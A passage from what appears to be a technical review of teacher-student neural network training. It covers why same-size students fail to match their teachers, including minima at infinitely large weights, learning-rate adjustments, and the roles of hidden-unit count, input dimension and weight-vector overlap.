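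Maximally dissimilar teachers did have the highest initial similarity, S, in the experiments. To test whether S also predicts the outcome for a single teacher, the group computed how often a randomly chosen successful start had a higher S than a randomly chosen failed one. For a useless predictor, this happens half the time. S predicted better than chance which students would reach zero loss and which would lose units outside the data. It predicted interior minima no better than chance, so starting close to the teacher does not help a student avoid them. As d grows, S tends toward zero even though the success rate mostly rises, so initial similarity is only part of the explanation.

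### Minima at infinitely large weights

Some students that seem to be at an interior minimum are still moving along one of the flat channels that Martinelli and colleagues described in 2025. As the output weights of two units grow in opposite directions there, their input weight vectors become equal. Write the two input weight vectors as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length one, and the output weights as c/2 + s/(2ε) and c/2 − s/(2ε). As ε shrinks to zero, the large output weights turn the small difference between the units into a derivative, and the pair's output approaches

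c σ(w·x) + s (Δ·x) σ′(w·x)

The second term is a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate, σ′(w·x), that switches it on and off. Some networks include such gated linear units by design. Two ordinary units can only approximate a gated unit, and the approximation improves as their output weights grow. If a gated unit fits the target better than anything nearby with finite weights, the loss keeps falling forever.

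The loss falls extremely slowly, though. The error of the approximation is proportional to ε², and so is the loss that training can still remove. The size A of the output weights is proportional to 1/ε, so the remaining loss is proportional to 1/A² and its slope along the channel to 1/A³. Under gradient flow, dA/dt is then proportional to 1/A³, so A grows as the fourth root of time, and reaching output weights ten times larger takes 10,000 times as long. In the experiments, 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred, even in small networks. The researchers then repeatedly halved ε by hand and let training continue, and the loss kept falling toward a limit.

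Optimizers with finite steps do not get even that far. The channel becomes flatter along its length, but the curvature across it grows in proportion to 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η is stable only up to a curvature of 2/η, so it stops making progress when ε is roughly proportional to √η. In a small example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam both got stuck near the entrance. An experimenter using either would see what looks like an ordinary flat minimum.

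Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from random starts and found channels with every dataset, more often when the target was rough. Most targets were not teacher networks, so these results do not measure how often same-size students end in channels. Their small example does use a teacher, but it has biases and the student has none, so the student cannot reach zero loss. Its best possible fit is at the end of a channel.

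The same paper measured how often students stop on the lines of critical points that Fukumizu and Amari described. Without biases, 10% to 30% of small networks ended on a stable stretch of such a line, with two units sharing the same input weights, but almost none did when the networks had biases. A stretch is stable only if the eigenvalues of a certain matrix all have the same sign, and a bias adds one dimension to that matrix, which makes this less likely.

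Some of the interior minima that Sandbrink and colleagues counted may be channels or unfinished runs. A student in a channel has a positive loss and all its kinks inside the data, so it fits the definition of an interior minimum. Sandbrink and colleagues included every saved run without an additional test for convergence. They did compute the smallest Hessian eigenvalue, but with ReLU and trainable output weights it cannot be positive at any minimum, because multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its output weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged.

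### Faster output weights and slower biases

Many units' kinks moved outside the range of the data before their output weights had the right sign, so Sandbrink and colleagues tried giving the output weights more time to reach it. They multiplied the learning rate of the output weights and output bias by a factor such as 10 and divided the learning rate of the hidden biases by the same factor. Success rates rose substantially for all three kinds of teacher, mainly because fewer kinks left the data range. The opposite change pushed more kinks out of the range and lowered the success rates.

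The conservation law for a single ReLU unit explains part of the effect. With learning rates ηₐ for the output weight, η_w for the input weights and η_b for the bias, the constant quantity becomes

a²/ηₐ − ‖w‖²/η_w − b²/η_b

The student that could never succeed starts with a = −0.1, ‖w‖ = 0.1 and b = 0. With equal learning rates, the constant is zero and the sign of a cannot change. With ηₐ = 10, η_w = 1 and η_b = 0.1, the constant is 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009, so a can pass through zero while the input weights are still nonzero. The lower learning rate on the bias also keeps the kink inside the data for longer, so the unit still has a useful gradient when a changes sign.

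Adam did not raise the success rates. It adapts each weight's step size to that weight's recent gradients, but it does not systematically favor output weights over biases, and kinks still moved outside the range of the data.

In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, training the output weights gave same-size students of orthonormal teachers no advantage. This is consistent with the remedy working elsewhere, because these networks have no biases, so every kink passes through the origin and none can leave the data. The students instead get stuck at interior minima with reversed units. Training the output weights does not remove these minima, because any change it allows near them could already be made by changing the input weights.

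The two experiments also used different learning rates. Huang and colleagues trained the output weights at the ordinary rate, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues sped them up relative to the other weights. In their analysis of fast output weights, Martinelli and colleagues note that learning rates affect a student's path but not the location of the critical points. Different rates can therefore help students avoid traps outside the data, but students that start close to those traps can still get caught. For orthonormal teachers, faster output weights would likewise leave every local minimum in place, although they might change how many students end there.

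## How difficulty changes with hidden units per input dimension

The directions of a teacher's input weight vectors affect the success rate, and the vectors have less room to point in different directions when the input dimension d is small. Martinelli and colleagues measure a teacher's complexity by its number of hidden units per input dimension, r/d. In their grid of 150 teachers, students did worse as r/d increased.

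The grid could test whether the ratio itself matters, because most ratios occur at several sizes. For example, r/d = 1 when r and d are both 2, both 4 or both 8, so these three combinations should be about equally hard if the ratio determines difficulty. However, Martinelli and colleagues plotted one dot per run and gave no success rates for individual combinations. The clearest numbers come from a later experiment.

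### Success rates by width and dimension

Sandbrink and colleagues raised r from 2 to 16 with d fixed at 2, and d from 2 to 16 with r fixed at 4. The table gives the success rates of same-size students for the study's standard teachers, whose input weights are drawn from a normal distribution.

| r | d | r/d | ReLU | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 27% | 9% | 23% |
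| 4 | 2 | 2 | 48% | 30% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 77% | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 74% | 66% | 95% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 79% | 77% | 98% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 63% | 66% | 95% |

Success mostly rises as r/d falls from 8 to 0.5. The two settings with r/d = 1 also have fairly similar success rates, which differ by at most 15 percentage points for every combination of the three kinds of teacher and three activation functions. By comparison, going from d = 2 to d = 4 with four random units raises the rate by 25 to 36 points.

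The figures for r = 16 are uncertain because many runs did not finish. Only 289 of the 1,500 ReLU runs finished, and 30 of those succeeded. The success rate over all 1,500 would be 2% if every unfinished run had failed and 83% if every one had succeeded. The softplus figure is based on 823 runs and the tanh figure on 432.

About a third of the runs at d = 16 are missing. The cause is probably a missing batch rather than hard runs reaching the time limit, because all nine combinations of teacher and activation function have a similar number of finished runs (1,000 to 1,026 each). ReLU success fell from 79% to 63%, and it would still have fallen to 75% if all 500 missing runs had succeeded.

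Sandbrink and colleagues write that fitting becomes easier as d increases, but success fell between d = 8 and d = 16 in eight of the nine combinations. They do not explain the drop. It may occur because random student vectors start out less similar to the teacher's vectors in higher dimensions. Chance differences between teachers may also contribute, since each setting has only ten teachers of each kind.

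### The number of units matters too

A same-size student has to match all r teacher units, so success should become less likely as r grows even if the units do not affect one another. If each unit were matched independently with probability p, the success rate would be p^r. For random ReLU teachers at d = 2, the 67% success rate at r = 2 gives p ≈ 0.82. The formula then predicts 45%, 20% and 4% for r = 4, 8 and 16. The measured rates are 48%, 27% and 10%, so success falls no faster than it would if units were matched independently. This is consistent with failures in which a unit's kink moves outside the data, because that can happen to a single unit.

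Tanh and softplus students, by contrast, fail much more often than the same calculation predicts. For tanh, the predicted success rates are 97%, 95% and 89%, but the measured rates are 67%, 23% and 0.5%. With these activation functions, each additional unit at d = 2 makes the others harder to match.

Experiments with orthonormal teachers provide stronger evidence that r/d is not the only cause of difficulty. Safran and Shamir kept r/d at 1, and the share of trapped students still rose from 0.3% at r = 6 to 94% at r = 20. Huang and colleagues found nearly the same result in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, where success fell from 98.8% to 5.2% with 10,000 runs per width. If each unit's chance of success had stayed the same as at r = 6, 96% of the students would still have succeeded at r = 20.

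Lowering r/d does not remove these local minima. Safran and Shamir proved that the minima they found persist in any input dimension above r, and the equations that Huang and colleagues solve for the minima do not contain d. For a teacher with 20 orthonormal units, every local minimum present in 20 input dimensions is also present in a million, where r/d is 0.00002.

The dimension can still affect how often students reach a trap, because it affects where they start. The cosine between a random student vector and a teacher vector is typically about 1/√d. But a high dimension does not prevent failure. When Huang and colleagues used random teachers in 784 dimensions, with r/d below 0.03, students still ended at the same loss levels.

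### Crowded vectors have to overlap

For many teachers, r/d is closely related to how much the input weight vectors overlap. To see how much they must overlap, take r vectors of length one and put the cosines of the angles between them in an r × r matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to r. In d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each equals r/d, which gives r²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the r diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining entries, r(r − 1), gives

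average squared cosine ≥ (r − d) / (d(r − 1))

The weight vectors of r hidden units in d input dimensions can all be perpendicular if r is at most d. If r is larger than d, the Welch bound implies that at least one pair has a cosine with absolute value at least √((r − d)/(d(r − 1))). For eight units in two dimensions, this is 0.65. A direct argument gives a stronger result in two dimensions. Eight lines through the origin share 180°, so two of them are at most 22.5° apart, and the cosine of the corresponding vectors has absolute value at least 0.92.

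Random vectors usually overlap more than they have to. Their average squared cosine is 1/d for any r, so a typical cosine is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.18 in 32. A unit's squared cosines with the other r − 1 units sum to (r − 1)/d on average. The table shows these quantities for eight units.

| d | r/d | Welch bound | Typical cosine, random vectors | Total squared overlap of one unit, random vectors |
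|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For random teachers, r/d is roughly the total overlap between one hidden unit and all the others. The hidden units of an orthonormal teacher don't overlap at any r/d, so the ratio doesn't measure overlap for these teachers.

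The teachers in the grid of 150 have the same average squared cosine of 1/d, but those with small d often also have exactly parallel vectors. A teacher with eight units in two dimensions has at least four parallel pairs, while such pairs almost never occur in 32 dimensions. Changing d in this grid therefore changes the teachers' geometry as well as r/d.

Changing the input dimension d also changes the students' starting weights. Martinelli and colleagues drew each input weight with variance 2/(d + m), so a student's starting vectors have a typical length of √(2d/(d + m)). For same-size students with eight units, this length doubles from 0.63 at d = 2 to 1.26 at d = 32.

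### How overlap slows training

Two teacher units with similar vectors are hard to tell apart. Suppose that both have output weight 1 and that the angle δ between their vectors is small. A student can replace them with one ReLU unit whose vector is their sum. For Gaussian inputs, the resulting loss is about

L ≈ 0.027 δ³, with δ in radians

On average, the closest two of eight random vectors in a plane are 5.6° apart. At that angle, a student that uses one unit in place of the two has a loss of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. With 16 vectors, the closest two are 1.4° apart and the loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The student therefore gains very little by learning the two units separately, although it has to do so to reach zero loss.

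The small gain also makes the separation slow. If two student units start at the merged solution and share its length equally, the curvature in the direction that separates them is about −(2/π) sin(δ/2). At δ = 5.6°, a small separation takes about 22 units of time to double, compared with 1.2 for perpendicular teachers. At 1.4° it takes about 89. This may partly explain why Martinelli and colleagues saw very slow training for teachers with r/d ≥ 1. Some failures on crowded teachers may also be runs that ended before training had finished.

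### Evidence that overlap matters more than the ratio

The maximally dissimilar teachers of Sandbrink and colleagues help to separate overlap from r/d. Four vectors can all be perpendicular to each other only in four or more dimensions, so these teachers lose their overlap between d = 2 and d = 4, apart from the noise the researchers added. That noise leaves typical cosines of about 0.13 at d = 4, 8 and 16, so r/d falls across these three values while the overlap stays nearly the same.

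Success rose when the overlap disappeared at d = 4, from 65% to 81% for ReLU, from 80% to 89% for softplus and from 82% to 99% for tanh. It did not keep rising as r/d fell from 1 to 0.25. At d = 8 and 16, the rates were 82% and 73% for ReLU, 91% and 87% for softplus, and 98% and 96% for tanh. We would expect this if r/d affects success mainly through overlap. Most of the evidence comes from ReLU and softplus, because tanh had little room to improve beyond d = 4.

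This explanation is also consistent with the results for the minimally dissimilar teachers, where success with tanh rose from 38% at d = 2 to 95% at d = 16. Their vectors always lie within 22.5° of a common direction, but they spread out within that range as d increases. In two dimensions, the closest two of four vectors are on average only 3° apart. In 16 dimensions, most of the vectors lie near the edge of the range and lean in different directions, so a typical pair is about 29° apart.

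The input dimension d may also have a small effect unrelated to overlap between teacher units. Sandbrink and colleagues trained single-unit students from random starts on single-unit teachers, where no such overlap is possible, and the success rate still rose slightly with d.

Overlap does not explain all the differences between teachers either. Only 0.2% of same-size students matched one of the grid's teachers with r = 4 and d = 16, while 63% matched random ReLU teachers of the same size. At d = 16, even the grid's vectors are usually far from parallel. The two experiments also used different activation functions, biases and inputs, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap.

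### Why tensor methods struggle when r exceeds d

Tensor methods, which Zhong and colleagues used to find a starting point near the teacher, show another way in which crowding makes teachers harder to recover. Suppose that we know the teacher's third-order tensor, the sum of v₁^⊗3, …, vᵣ^⊗3. A standard way to extract the vectors is to start from a guess u and repeatedly replace it with

Σᵢ (vᵢ·u)² vᵢ

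rescaled to length one. If the teacher vectors are perpendicular and u = v₁, the result is v₁ again. Otherwise every other vector vᵢ is added to v₁ with a weight equal to its squared cosine with v₁. For eight units in two dimensions, these seven weights add up to at least 3 on average, while v₁ itself has a weight of 1. The other units therefore contribute more than the one we are looking for.

If the teacher vectors are linearly independent, the method first uses the second-order matrix to find a transformation that makes them perpendicular. No such transformation exists when r > d, because at most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions. The third-order tensor may also contain too little information. In two dimensions it has only four distinct entries, which cannot determine eight angles. The method then needs higher-order tensors, which are noisier when estimated from random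 data.

Gradient descent minimizes a loss that depends on the same information as tensor decomposition, although it does not decompose tensors itself. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) describes learning a network as a "tensor-sensing" problem, because the teacher's outputs depend on tensors of many orders, all built from the same weights. The loss is a weighted sum of the mismatches at each order. For ReLU units with weight vectors of length one, the fourth-order mismatch has 1/12 the weight of the second-order mismatch, the sixth-order mismatch 1/40 and the eighth-order mismatch 1/90. If two teachers differ only at high orders, a student trained on one can therefore match the other instead and still have a low loss.

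### Theory for wide networks at a fixed ratio

Most exact theory keeps the number of hidden units small while d goes to infinity, so r/d goes to zero. Newer work lets both grow together at a fixed ratio. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, derived how many noise-free examples n the best possible method needs to learn a random teacher whose activation function is σ(z) = z²:

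n/d² = r/d − ½(r/d)² for r ≤ d, and n/d² = ½ for r ≥ d

The result matches a count of the teacher's free parameters. The sum of (vᵢ·x)² over all units depends only on a symmetric d × d matrix. The teacher has rd weights, but rotating its units into one another leaves the matrix unchanged, so only about rd − r²/2 parameters are free. Once r reaches d, the matrix can have any rank and has about d²/2 free entries. The required number of examples is 0.22d² for r/d = 0.25, 0.375d² for 0.5 and 0.5d² for 1, and it stays at 0.5d² for larger ratios, such as r/d = 4.

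With quadratic activations, a larger r/d can even make optimization easier. Maillard and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Du and Lee that the loss has no spurious local minima when the student has at least d hidden units. For a student the size of its teacher, this means r/d ≥ 1, the range in which the students in the grid had the most trouble. The result does not carry over to ReLU and tanh students because they have to match the teacher's individual units, whereas a quadratic student can also reach zero loss with a rotated version of the teacher's weights.

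Zhou and colleagues cover general activation functions. Their student and teacher have the same width, random starting weights and output weights fixed at equal values, and each training step uses a new example. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. At this stage it has learned the teacher's weights only up to a rotation, and its overlaps with individual teacher units are still about 1/√d. Specialization, when student units begin to match particular teacher units, takes much longer. At a fixed r/d, the estimated time grows in proportion to

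r^s / (log r)^(s − 2)

where s is the lowest order above two that contributes to the loss. For tanh s = 3, and for ReLU and softplus s = 4. Doubling a ReLU network from 100 to 200 units while also doubling d would therefore take about 12 times as long, although the number of weights only quadruples.

Training time grows with the size of the network even when r/d is constant, so the ratio alone does not determine it. However, this estimate is for very large networks, and it gives the time until specialization begins, not the share of students that reach zero loss. Zhou and colleagues also cite a theory that gives the number of examples needed for general activation functions, but it describes the best possible learner, not gradient descent.

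### An experiment to separate width, dimension and overlap

In all of these experiments, at least two of the three quantities change together or one of them stays at a single value. Three sets of teachers could separate them:

| Teachers | What changes | What stays the same | Expected result if only r/d matters | Expected result if only overlap matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight vectors in a plane, padded with zeros to d = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | r/d falls from 4 to 0.25 | r and all overlaps | Success rises | No change |
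| Eight vectors in 32 dimensions, with the same cosine c between every pair, from 0 to 0.8 | Overlap | r and d | No change | Success falls as c grows |
| Perpendicular vectors with r = d = 2, 4, 8 and 16 | r and d | r/d = 1 and no overlap | No change | No change |

If the success rate drops in the last set, the number of units matters by itself, as it did for Safran and Shamir's ReLU teachers. Their teachers had no biases and only positive output weights, so repeating the test with biases and output weights of both signs would be useful.

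The teachers in the second set are easy to construct. Take nine perpendicular vectors e₀, e₁, …, e₈ of length one and set

vᵢ = √c e₀ + √(1 − c) eᵢ

Each vᵢ has length one, and the cosine between any two is c. Unlike in a plane, the number of units and the dimension do not limit c.

The starting weights in the first set need care. If a student's added coordinates all start at zero, gradient flow on the population loss keeps them at zero, and training follows the same path for every d. So any effect of d must come from the part of the starting vectors that lies outside the teacher's plane. The experimenter should compare students that start with and without this part, keeping the starting vectors the same length for every d.

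Ten teachers per setting would be too few. If success rates vary between teachers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over ten teachers has a standard error of about 9 points, enough to hide many of the differences in this section. With 50 teachers, the standard error is about 4 points. Each student should also train until it reaches zero loss or passes a test for a local minimum, and unfinished runs should be reported separately. Students are most likely to be still improving slowly, rather than stuck at a local minimum, when their teacher's vectors overlap strongly.
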